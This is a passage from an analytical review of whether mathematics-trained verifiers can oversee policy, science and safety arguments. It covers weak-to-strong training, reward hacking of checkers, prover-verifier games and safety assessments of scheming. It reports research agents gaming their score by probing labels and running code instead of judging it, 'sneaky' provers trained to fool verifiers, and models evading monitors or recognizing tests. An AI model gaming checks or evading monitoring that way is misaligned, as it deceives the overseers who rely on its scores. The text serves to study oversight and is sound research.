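The large gain on IFEval may have little to do with the critic, because the strong model also got a second try. Jin and colleagues did not test letting it revise without criticism, but they did test criticisms that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. Over 16 attempts, the strong model satisfied 77.8% of the IFEval tasks at least once without criticism, 88.0% with these bad criticisms and 90.8% with ordinary ones, so most of the gain remained even when the criticism was bad. On the science questions, the corresponding figures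 were 83.8%, 83.3% and 90.4%, which suggests that the content of the criticism mattered there.

The team then trained the strong model to answer as it would after good criticism, using only criticisms that a rubric rated useful and that led to a correct revised answer. Average accuracy on 121 science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The method reduces what the critic needs to know, but this training still needs an answer key to select the criticisms.

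Another approach is to take from a weak model only what reliable feedback taught it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a small model that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning. The small model scored 51.3% on AIME 2024, and the larger student model scored 56.7%. The student's score fell to about 50% when it learned to imitate the small model.

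The student's reward was then based on how training had changed the small model. The reward for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the small model's probability for that token after training to its probability before. If training doubled a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is log 2, which is positive even though the small model still gives the token a probability below one half. The student's score rose to 63.1%. The small model passed on the effect of feedback without its own limitations, but the feedback came from checkable mathematics and the test was also in mathematics.

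### Automated weak-to-strong research

Researchers can automate the search for better weak-to-strong methods because performance gap recovered (PGR) gives them a number to improve. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave this search to nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. In the experiments, a model with half a billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion in choosing the better of two chat replies.

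Burns and colleagues had recovered only about 10% of the performance gap on the preference task. On a version of that task, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap (a PGR of 0.23). The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The poor result Burns and colleagues got was therefore not a fixed limit, at least for small models.

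Several of the methods used information already in the strong model. One looked, without using labels, for a direction in the model's activations whose verdict reversed when the two replies were swapped, as a real preference should. It then gave more weight to training examples where this verdict agreed with the weak label, and reached a PGR of 0.93.

The team also tried the agents' methods on judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the strong model's untrained judgements were much weaker. In both cases, the researchers trained a new student on weak labels from the new subject, so they transferred the method for training a checker and did not reuse a checker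 trained on mathematics to judge code.

The team tried one of the leading methods with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production systems, and the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they failed to draw out the model's preferences, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some changed one prediction at a time and watched the PGR to work out the correct labels. In the programming task, some ran the code instead of judging it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues caught these tricks and tested the methods on new data. But a search like this still needs an answer key to compute the score. The researchers hope that a general solution found on gradable tasks would also work on tasks that nobody can grade.

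### What separates these experiments from the plan

Each kind of experiment holds fixed something that the transfer plan changes:

| | Easy-to-hard | Weak-to-strong | Transfer plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Same | Same | Changes |
| Difficulty | Rises | Usually the same | Usually rises |
| Training labels | Reliable, for easy problems | Flawed, for the target task | Reliable, for mathematics and code |
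| Answer key for testing | Yes | Yes | No |

Easy-to-hard results support using these verifiers to oversee uncheckable work, such as a policy memo, only if judging that work is, for the model, a harder version of judging a proof. That is plausible for parts of the memo. Checking a budget calculation or noticing that two paragraphs contradict each other resembles finding an error in a long mathematical solution. But deciding whether evidence from one city applies to another is a different kind of task from checking mathematics, however hard the mathematics is.

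Weak-to-strong training needs a supervisor for the target task. People could supply flawed labels for policy memos, but the checker would then be relying on those labels rather than on its mathematical training. Developers could instead have the mathematics-trained checker label the memos, then train a stronger model on its verdicts. This could work only if the verdicts already contain useful information about policy work and the stronger model doesn't learn the checker's mistakes. The first condition is doubtful for law and philosophy, where mathematics verifiers barely improved on voting in experiments.

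Even together, easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong results do not show that a verifier trained on checkable answers can oversee uncheckable work. The verifier might handle harder mathematics and learn well from flawed mathematical labels, but still apply the wrong standard to a memo.

### The case for latent knowledge

The best argument that the gap can be closed is that a large language model already has the ability to judge policy reasoning. Its training text includes audits, court judgments, referee reports and arguments about failed programmes, and probably many objections that an improvement after a reform need not be due to the reform. Mathematical training would then only have to get the model to report whether reasoning is sound instead of continuing the text plausibly.

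Several findings fit this view. Ten easy examples can improve answers to much harder questions, and training on flawed labels can make the truth easier to find inside a model. Hase and colleagues suggest that such training may encourage models to rely on an internal representation of truthfulness, which should not depend on the subject or its difficulty. In Gorbett and Jana's experiments, a low probability assigned to an answer by the model was a much better sign of error than the model's stated verdict, so models can contain relevant information that their verdicts don't reflect. If soundness has a single internal representation, labels from mathematics could be enough to connect it to the checker's verdicts in every subject.

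This would also explain why a checker could work without labels in the new subject. Training on the mathematics labels would elicit knowledge that the model acquired elsewhere, much as training on ten school questions did in the easy-to-hard experiments.

But a model's knowledge of how to judge memos does not determine which rule it learns from mathematics. It could learn to accept work if each step follows strictly from what came before, or if a careful expert would accept the reasoning. Both rules give the same result on almost every worked solution in algebra, so the training labels can barely distinguish between them. They give different results on policy memos, because nearly every recommendation based on evidence fails the strict rule. The model may understand both rules perfectly well, but something other than that understanding has to determine which one it learns.

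Correct labels and more of the same mathematics problems do not remove this ambiguity. Training on several subjects with different standards of evidence would reduce it, because fewer rules would fit all of them. This is a reason to expect the mixed-subject verifiers of Zeng and colleagues to transfer better than verifiers trained on mathematics alone.

### When a supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern

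The argument is weaker if a mathematics-trained checker supervises a stronger model on the target work. Suppose the checker labels 1,000 policy memos and gets 200 wrong. If the mistakes are random, the stronger model has no simple way to predict them. The rule that best fits the labels is then the true one, so the stronger model could become far more accurate than the checker.

Now suppose all 200 mistakes are memos like the one on congestion charges, which treat a fall in traffic after a reform as proof that the reform caused it. The checker passes every one. A student that learns to judge everything correctly except these memos matches all 1,000 labels, while one that judges everything correctly matches only 800. Training therefore favours the flawed student, and more labels from the same checker would only make the pattern clearer. The checker is 80% accurate in both cases, but if the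 ceiling is 95%, the PGR could approach 100% in the first and would be 0% in the second.

An inequality from theoretical work on weak-to-strong training describes the difference. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives it as

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε),

where misfit measures how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels and ε is a remainder that is small under favourable conditions. A student that resists scattered mistakes has a large misfit and can improve on its teacher. A student that reproduces a systematic mistake has no misfit, so the inequality promises no improvement.

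*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one, because a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. A checker that is 75% accurate with scattered errors could train a better student than one that is 85% accurate but consistently wrong about one kind of case. To tell whether a checker's errors are scattered or consistent, a developer needs some clean labels, which are scarce for uncheckable work.

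A stronger student's latent knowledge is more likely to correct for a mathematics verifier's missing facts than for its wrong standards. The verifier may lack facts about hospitals, tariffs and court procedure, but these gaps are spread over many topics, and a student that knows the facts might not copy the resulting mistakes. A wrong standard is easier to copy. Kamoi and colleagues' verifier marked down a harmless rounding, and a student could learn from a handful of such labels to penalize approximate figures.

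The experiments give some grounds for optimism about whether students copy their supervisors' errors. In Burns and colleagues' work, larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Rewarding the student's confident predictions reduced copying further. But this technique helps only if those predictions are right, and it sometimes made results worse on datasets where larger models do worse than smaller ones. If a strong model has learned to treat a before-and-after comparison as proof, the reward would reinforce that habit.

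The team also warns that its experiments may understate the danger. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so a model trained on human judgements may learn to predict those judgements instead of the truth. The student models in the experiments had no comparable training in predicting the small models that supervised them.

Changing the kind of work makes copying worse. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka et al., 2025) found that strong students often did worse than their weak supervisors when the data changed in this way. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that, under such a shift, labels that are both confident and wrong can completely destabilize a student's learning. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that most existing studies assume clean data, although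 real supervisors and examples often share systematic biases.

Jeon and colleagues got better results by letting the student learn how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors. Their method beat the alternatives by over 30% on data unlike the training data, and it gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. A laboratory could try the same with several checkers. But if it had trained them all on mathematics, they might all reject approximate estimates, and the laboratory could mistake their agreement for confirmation that the estimates were wrong.

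## Using a transferred checker to train other models

A student model can copy a checker's mistakes even when trained on a fixed set of labels. Reinforcement learning is a harder test of the checker, because the generator keeps writing new work and shifts toward whatever the checker scores highly. The second half of premise 4 is that the checker stays accurate as this happens.

### Why choosing among answers is a milder test

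Suppose one in 1,000 of a generator's arguments contains a flaw that always earns the checker's highest score. With best-of-16, the developer will pick a flawed argument at most 1.6% of the time, because one must first appear among the 16 samples. In general, best-of-N can make any kind of answer at most N times as common as it was.

Training can keep making a flaw that the verifier favors more common, since each round starts from the generator that the last round produced. If every round doubled the odds of the flaw, from 1:999 to 2:999 and so on, about half of the generator's arguments would contain it after ten rounds. Most of the evidence that mathematics verifiers help with code, science or law comes from using them to choose among finished answers, so it is weak evidence of how they would perform as rewards.

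### How approval loses its value

Suppose a checker passes 95% of sound arguments and 10% of unsound ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 arguments in three situations:

| Situation | Sound arguments passed | Unsound arguments passed | Share of passed arguments that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half are sound | 475 | 50 | 90% |
| A tenth are sound | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| Half are sound, but training has raised the pass rate of unsound arguments to 60% | 475 | 300 | 61% |

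The checker could have stayed the same in the last case. Suppose it passes every unsound argument that treats a before-and-after comparison as proof, and rejects every other unsound argument. If these arguments grow from 10% to 60% of unsound work, the checker's pass rate for unsound work also rises from 10% to 60%. A developer who relied on the error rate measured before training would still believe that 90% of the passed arguments were sound.

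Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse how such errors affect learning. Their key quantity, J, is the pass rate for correct work minus the pass rate for incorrect work, which falls from 0.85 to 0.35 in the example. In their model, the share of wrong answers, p, falls at the rate

η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. The generator improves if J is positive, stands still if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. When the team trained a small model to write Python programs and added artificial errors to the rewards, the switch from improvement to decline came at zero, as predicted.

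If all wrong answers were equally likely to pass, as this formula assumes, the generator in the example would keep improving after the checker's decline, at about half the speed. But the before-and-after comparisons pass 100% of the time and sound arguments 95%, so training favours the comparisons even while J is 0.85 overall.

### Random errors and repeatable ones

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the generator can learn to reproduce the error. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and the model's accuracy on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. In another, accuracy was 85.6% with a sound checker and 0.6% with a checker that had one easily found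 loophole. The generator did not learn to use a loophole that worked only half the time.

A mathematics verifier would probably make the same errors repeatedly on policy work, because it would be applying the wrong standard. If it marked down approximate figures, the generator could learn to give falsely precise ones. Leniency is a danger too. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), training against an over-lenient checker gave worse results than training against an exact one in every replication.

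A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is only a rough guide to how well it works as a reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges at most 81% accurate made the generator worse, while judges at least 92% accurate improved it. But they also cite a case in which replacing a simpler answer checker with a much more accurate one in training added only 0.8 points.

### Step verifiers as rewards within mathematics

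Even in mathematics, a step verifier can be a poor reward. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained two generators using only the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter generator solved 31.2% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, compared with 71.1% when an answer key supplied the reward. The 7-billion-parameter generator solved 92.0% with the verifier and 92.3% with the answer key. Testing the verifier by itself could not have revealed that using it in place of an answer key would lead to much lower accuracy for the smaller generator but make almost no difference for the larger one.

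The team restored the smaller generator's accuracy to 71.0% by giving the answer key priority over the step verifier. They used the verifier's scores only when every attempt at a problem was wrong, since the key then gave no way to rank the attempts. This method can't be used for uncheckable work, which has no answer key.

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) got much better results without an answer key. They had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and labelled each step by majority vote. They then trained a generative step verifier on the labels and used its verdicts as the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter generator. The generator averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% after training with an answer key and 34.5% before either kind of training.

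A learned checker can therefore provide a better reward than an answer key, at least in mathematics. However, Rahman and colleagues had to find and block ways the generator earned reward without doing better work. Their verifier was also twice the generator's size, and developers overseeing their strongest models would lack that advantage.

Their results also show that a verifier can be better at finding errors but less useful as a reward. A verifier that gave only verdicts scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, while one that also explained its verdicts scored 65.7. But generators trained with the verdict-only verifier as the reward averaged 44.1%, compared with 47.4% for those trained with the one that gave explanations.

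### A checker that helped on one task and not on another

In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) tested whether a checker that works as a training signal on one task also works on another. A small model that reads images and text wrote four answers to each question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them without seeing the correct answer. Training then made the model more likely to give the highest-scoring answer and less likely to give the lowest-scoring one.

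| Test | Change on training questions | Change on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | +9.6 | +8.0 |
| MMMU (college subjects with images) | +3.8 | −0.8 |

The fall on MMMU amounts to only a few questions, since only 200 were held out. But across six combinations of models and checkers, accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 points on the training questions and fell by 1.4 on the held-out ones. In a separate experiment on science questions with images, accuracy rose by 5.1 points on the training questions and fell by 1.2 on the held-out ones.

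The checker was only part of the problem. When Lin replaced the checker's preferences on MMMU with correct ones, held-out accuracy rose by only 0.8 points on average, although accuracy on the training questions rose by 6.7 points. Most of what the models learned from those questions did not carry over to new ones, and the checker's errors were enough to make held-out accuracy fall slightly instead.

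To separate the two causes, Lin measures two angles between the directions in which training moves a model's parameters. The first is between the update from the checker's preferences and the update from correct preferences on the same questions. The second is between that correct update and the correct update for held-out questions. If the two angles add up to less than 90°, a small step in the checker's direction must help on the held-out questions. The sum was about 79° on MathVista and 140° for one combination on MMMU. A sum above 90° doesn't prove that training will do harm, but for the MMMU combination a direct measurement showed that the checker's update pointed slightly the wrong way.

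Measuring these angles requires correct labels, so a developer could not use them as a warning on uncheckable work. A simpler remedy that needs no labels is to train only on pairs in which the checker is highly confident about the preferred answer. When Lin did this, the average held-out change on MMMU went from −1.4 to +1.0. This works only if the checker's confidence predicts its accuracy, which may not be true in a new subject.

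The Gemini checkers were general models, so the study doesn't test whether training in mathematics transfers. It does show that a checker that was a good reward on one task won't necessarily be a good reward on a new one. The developer of a policy-writing model would be in a worse position than Lin, because they would have only the checker's rising scores and no accuracy figures for either set of questions.

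Medical questions are closer to policy work because they often need open-ended answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model learned from judges that graded its answers against written criteria. With a weak judge, its score on a separate medical test peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of the gain by step 450. With a stronger judge, the score kept rising. But Gupta and Joshi note that judges who did not see the criteria still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so a more accurate judge does not make up for flawed criteria. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, also found that high scores from model judges need not mean better work.

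### Prover-verifier games

Developers don't have to leave the checker unchanged while the generator learns. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained both in turn on grade-school mathematics. The generator, which they call the prover, was usually much larger than the verifier. The game has four steps:

1. The researchers divide the problems into two halves, one for training the verifier and one for training the prover.
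2. They train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the answer key to tell them apart.
3. They train the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns the most for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns the most for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, train a fresh verifier and repeat.

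The verifier thus keeps learning from the mistakes that fooled earlier versions. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find incorrect solutions that scored well. The researchers also attacked the verifiers with separately trained provers, some of them trained on rewards that were not part of the game. After the first round, 8,000 training steps were not enough for any of these provers to fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power.

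The game also made solutions easier for people to check. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became so hard to follow that people with 45 seconds to judge each one became slower and less accurate. People judging the helpful prover's solutions became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct.

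This is good evidence that training against a checker does not have to ruin it. But the game lowered accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only for right answers. The results also depended on the sizes of the models. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust.

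Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the prover's job between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution to make it easier to check while keeping the same answer. Their system solved 56.9% of problems, practically the same as the solver alone, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

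### What could replace the answer key

Both versions of the game need known answers, both to train the verifier on which solutions are correct and to confirm that the sneaky prover's solutions are wrong. Without known answers, a developer could reward the sneaky prover for a sound argument and then train the verifier to reject similar arguments.

Kirchner and colleagues tried a version without roles, in which the prover's only reward was the verifier's score. In each round they trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%, then used its solutions to train the next verifier. The prover's accuracy generally took longer to fall in later rounds, so the verifiers became more robust. But the researchers still used the answer key to label the solutions, and in a pilot study people did not get significantly better at checking them.

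For problems without trusted answers, they suggest using consistency or convincingness. Convincingness is risky because training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues found. Consistency means rewarding answers that agree with most of the model's other attempts. It can work for a while, but in one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

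A developer could instead have a sneaky prover insert a specific flaw into an argument, such as a reversed cause and effect. The developer would then know that the altered version is worse. This would replace the answer key for the sneaky role only, because the original argument may contain flaws that nobody planted. A verifier trained to prefer the original could learn to accept those flaws.

Occasional trusted checks are another option. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, correct labels for 20% of the problems kept a model trained on its own majority votes from collapsing, but only when the researchers chose which problems to label instead of picking them at random. More checking was needed when the generator could exploit a loophole. In the experiment where accuracy had fallen to 0.6%, preventing collapse required a perfect checker on every second training step, and the generator still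 kept using the loophole.

These checks have to cover the target work. Moonshot kept updating Kimi K2's critic on verifiable tasks during training, but checking answers to mathematics problems cannot reveal an error that appears only in policy arguments. A developer could pay a panel of experts to spend several days on each of a few hundred memos. The experts would catch mistakes that busy reviewers miss, but not mistakes they share with the checker.

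## What scientific, policy and safety arguments ask of a checker

Expert panels are expensive, so developers would like to know which parts of an argument a mathematics-trained checker could handle alone. Premise 3, that such a checker is equipped to judge the target work, can be true of some steps in an argument but not others. The three arguments below are invented and use simple numbers, but real papers, memos and safety reports contain the same kinds of steps.

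### A scientific argument

Suppose a team reports that a soil bacterium raises wheat yields:

| Step | What mathematical training covers | What else a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forty treated plots yielded 6.6 tonnes per hectare on average, and forty untreated plots yielded 6.0. | Nothing | The original records |
| 2. Treated plots therefore yielded 10% more. | The division | Nothing |
| 3. The difference has a standard error of 0.2 tonnes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. | 0.6 is three times 0.2 | Whether the plots are independent of each other |
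| 4. The plots differed only in the treatment, so the bacterium caused the difference. | The conclusion follows from the premise | Whether the premise is true |
| 5. Farmers who use the bacterium can expect about 10% more wheat. | Nothing | Whether other soils respond alike, and whether the team left out trials that found no effect |

Step 3 depends on a choice of statistical model as well as on calculation. The standard error measures how much the difference would vary by chance between trials, and the team calculated it as if each plot were a separate test. Suppose that each group of forty plots lay in four fields of ten, and that plots in the same field always do well or badly together. Forty plots then provide no more information than four. The standard error grows by a factor of √10, to about 0.63 tonnes, and the difference of 0.6 could easily be due to chance. Every calculation in the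 paper was correct, so to find the mistake a checker has to ask how the team laid out its plots.

Even strong models can have trouble choosing what to look at. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. That was one task, and it involved doing research rather than checking it, but a checker of step 3 has to make similar choices.

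### Finding known errors in papers

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) measured how well models find errors in real papers. Their benchmark, SPOT, has 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten models they tested, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error, so a reader would have to check about 16 reports to find one known error. SPOT counts every unlisted problem as a false alarm, and some may have been real errors, although the team considers this highly unlikely.

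Newer models do much better on mathematics. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested two systems on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the errors in a single attempt, and the Paper Assistant Tool, which runs on the same model, found 89.7%. The tool splits a paper into segments, spends more computation on the difficult ones, and has a separate agent check each segment with access to the whole paper. In one paper, Gemini's single attempt led it to accept a false claim, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

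Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with SPOT's 21.1%, but that comparison probably overstates the improvement. The older figure covers all 91 errors, including duplicated images, and comes from a stricter grader. With four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs.

The team gives no false-alarm rate for its test. The best indication comes from two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, where authors could have the tool review their papers before submission. It reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, and 857 authors answered a survey. About 56% of respondents at STOC and 65% at ICML described the feedback as mostly or entirely factual. Among the most common complaints was that the tool wrongly said a proof was incorrect. Those reviews used an older model, so the false-alarm rate may now be lower.

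High recall on SPOT would also leave much of the wheat argument untested. Of its 91 errors, 37 are in equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated figures, and 18 are values that don't match between text, tables and figures. Only six concern statistical reporting or the setup of an experiment. Son and colleagues also dropped errors that a reader could detect only with outside data or code, and errors that the papers' authors had not admitted. This made the answer key trustworthy but excluded most disputes about whether a result holds elsewhere.

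The ICML version of the Paper Assistant Tool points out confounding factors and missing comparisons, and 31% of the ICML authors who responded ran new experiments because of its review. A model can evidently raise useful objections of this kind. Nobody has counted how many the tool missed in those papers, because that would require a list of everything the authors should have considered. Both studies used general models rather than verifiers trained on mathematics, so neither measures what mathematical training contributes.

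### A policy argument

The memo recommending a congestion charge looks like this when its steps are written out:

| Step | What mathematical training covers | What else a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Traffic in another city fell by 12% after it introduced a charge. | Nothing | The traffic counts |
| 2. Traffic in similar cities without a charge fell by 2%, so the charge cut traffic by about 10%. | The subtraction | Whether those cities are a fair comparison |
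| 3. A charge here would cut daily traffic from 200,000 vehicles to 180,000. | The multiplication | Whether drivers here have similar alternatives |
| 4. At $5 per vehicle on 250 days a year, it would raise $225 million. | The multiplication | Whether every driver would pay |
| 5. Faster journeys for bus passengers matter more than the cost to drivers. | Whether the memo applies its own weights consistently | Whose gains and losses should count for how much |
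| 6. The city should introduce the charge. | Whether this follows from the earlier steps | Whether the memo ignored a better option, such as bus lanes |

Steps 3 and 4 are forecasts. If the city introduces the charge, officials can count the vehicles and the money a year later, but they still won't see what traffic would have been without it. If the city rejects the memo, nobody will find out whether the forecasts were right. Developers could train a checker on old forecasts whose outcomes they know, but those would come mostly from policies that governments chose to adopt.

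Step 5 is a value judgement that traffic counts cannot settle. Suppose the charge would save bus passengers 5 million hours a year and cost drivers who switch to slower transport 3.5 million. If everyone's time is valued at $16 an hour, the charge produces a gain of $24 million. If drivers' time is valued at $20 and bus passengers' at $12, because drivers earn more, it produces a loss of $10 million. A mathematics-trained checker can confirm both sums and point out that the recommendation depends on the weights, but it cannot learn from an answer key which weights to use. If developers trained it on people's approval instead, it would learn those people's values, and its score would reflect them while being presented as a measure of correctness.

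Expert judgement is a weak substitute for an answer key, even on the factual parts of a policy argument. Carlsmith counts some political debate as conceptual research, like philosophy, and finds disagreement in such research more widespread and harder to resolve than in the empirical sciences. Economists have plenty of data but often can't run controlled experiments, so they have to fit curves to whatever data exists.

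Carlsmith still thinks human judgement provides some signal, and by April 2025 considered the best models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. These are impressions rather than measurements. Measuring is difficult because, as Carlsmith notes, the truth is harder to establish in these areas and people agree less about what good work looks like.

### A safety argument

Suppose a developer argues that its staff can safely use a new model:

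| Step | What mathematical training covers | What else a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In 10,000 test conversations, the model never tried to evade monitoring. | The count | Whether the tests would have revealed an attempt |
| 2. With 95% confidence, it does so in fewer than 0.03% of such conversations. | The calculation | Whether the conversations were independent |
| 3. The model behaves the same way in real use. | Nothing | How it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test |
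| 4. A monitor caught 90 of 100 attempts that testers staged, so it misses about 10%. | The division | Whether the model's own attempts would resemble the staged ones |
| 5. Fewer than about 0.003% of real conversations therefore contain an attempt that the monitor misses. | The multiplication | Whether steps 3 and 4 hold |
| 6. The risk of serious harm is low. | Little | Other routes to harm, and how much damage one missed attempt could do |

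Bowkis and colleagues call the end product of such reasoning an overall safety assessment. Theirs estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimate has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. If a laboratory gives each of many models a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred of them should turn out to be scheming.

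Since a laboratory can't safely deploy the model to find out, researchers measure proxies, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge what the results imply about the model they care about, and whether steps 3 and 4 hold depends on that judgement. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

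Some work that looks like ordinary programming also requires judgement. An agent that tests another model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret the results. In one of Bowkis and colleagues' examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. The code may still run correctly, so a checker that looked only for bugs would miss the problem.

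### Ten papers with one assumption

A laboratory would combine many results in an overall safety assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, together they make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten is unreliable.

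Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose the laboratory starts with a 50% probability that the model is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. Ten independent papers multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which reduces the probability of scheming to about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, that the papers' results don't change this chance, and that the results mean nothing if the theory is wrong. The probability of scheming is then

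0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%.

That is about 50 times the first estimate. Ten more papers of the same kind would lower the first estimate to about one in a million, but the second would stay at 5%. A checker could read all twenty papers, find no mistakes, and still approve an assessment that was far too confident.

A checker trained on mathematics can do the calculation once someone has written down what the papers share, but finding out what they share is much harder. Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of dependence: the agents that wrote the papers have the same weights and training, the human reviewers have the same biases, and the research relies on the same methods and concepts. Comparing the papers two at a time may not reveal the dependence. Suppose papers A and B each have an even chance of being wrong, independently, and paper C is wrong whenever exactly one of them is. Any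 two papers are then independent, but knowing whether each of those two is wrong is enough to work out whether the third is.

The dependence can also change suddenly. Many papers might assume that a model cannot influence its own training. If a new model learns to do so, all their conclusions become doubtful at once. A laboratory could make the evidence simpler to combine by having an agent choose a few key papers and ignore the rest, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from forecasting and safety engineering, where analysts use networks of probabilities to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other.

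An assessment can also be overconfident when the results it relies on share no assumptions. If an argument needs six steps, and each independently has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is about 74%. A step verifier that approved every step scoring above 0.9 would still pass the whole argument. Dependence can help in this case, because if the steps tend to fail together, all six are more likely to hold. A reviewer therefore has to know whether several results are separate reasons for one conclusion or successive steps toward it.

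### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains a real safety argument of this kind. Its section on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that Anthropic has considered enough ways for harm to occur. Four separate arguments support the claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. One draws on experience with earlier models and another on tests of the current ones. Both arguments could be weaker than they look if models recognize tests and behave better in them. Anthropic lists this among the section's limitations and says such awareness may be more common than it believes.

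In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

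A checker that scored only the conclusion would have found no disagreement. The reasons matter because they imply different things for the next model. If the risk is low because a model can't cause a catastrophe, a more capable model needs a new argument, but if it is low because training reliably produces well-behaved models, much of the old argument may still apply. Waiting would not show who was right about the July models either, because both explanations predict that no catastrophe occurs.

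The internal version contained examples that the public one did not, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version could not have discovered this by checking steps, however skillfully. New events can matter just as much. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. A checker could not have found those incidents by rereading the February argument.

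### When a partial checker helps and when it misleads

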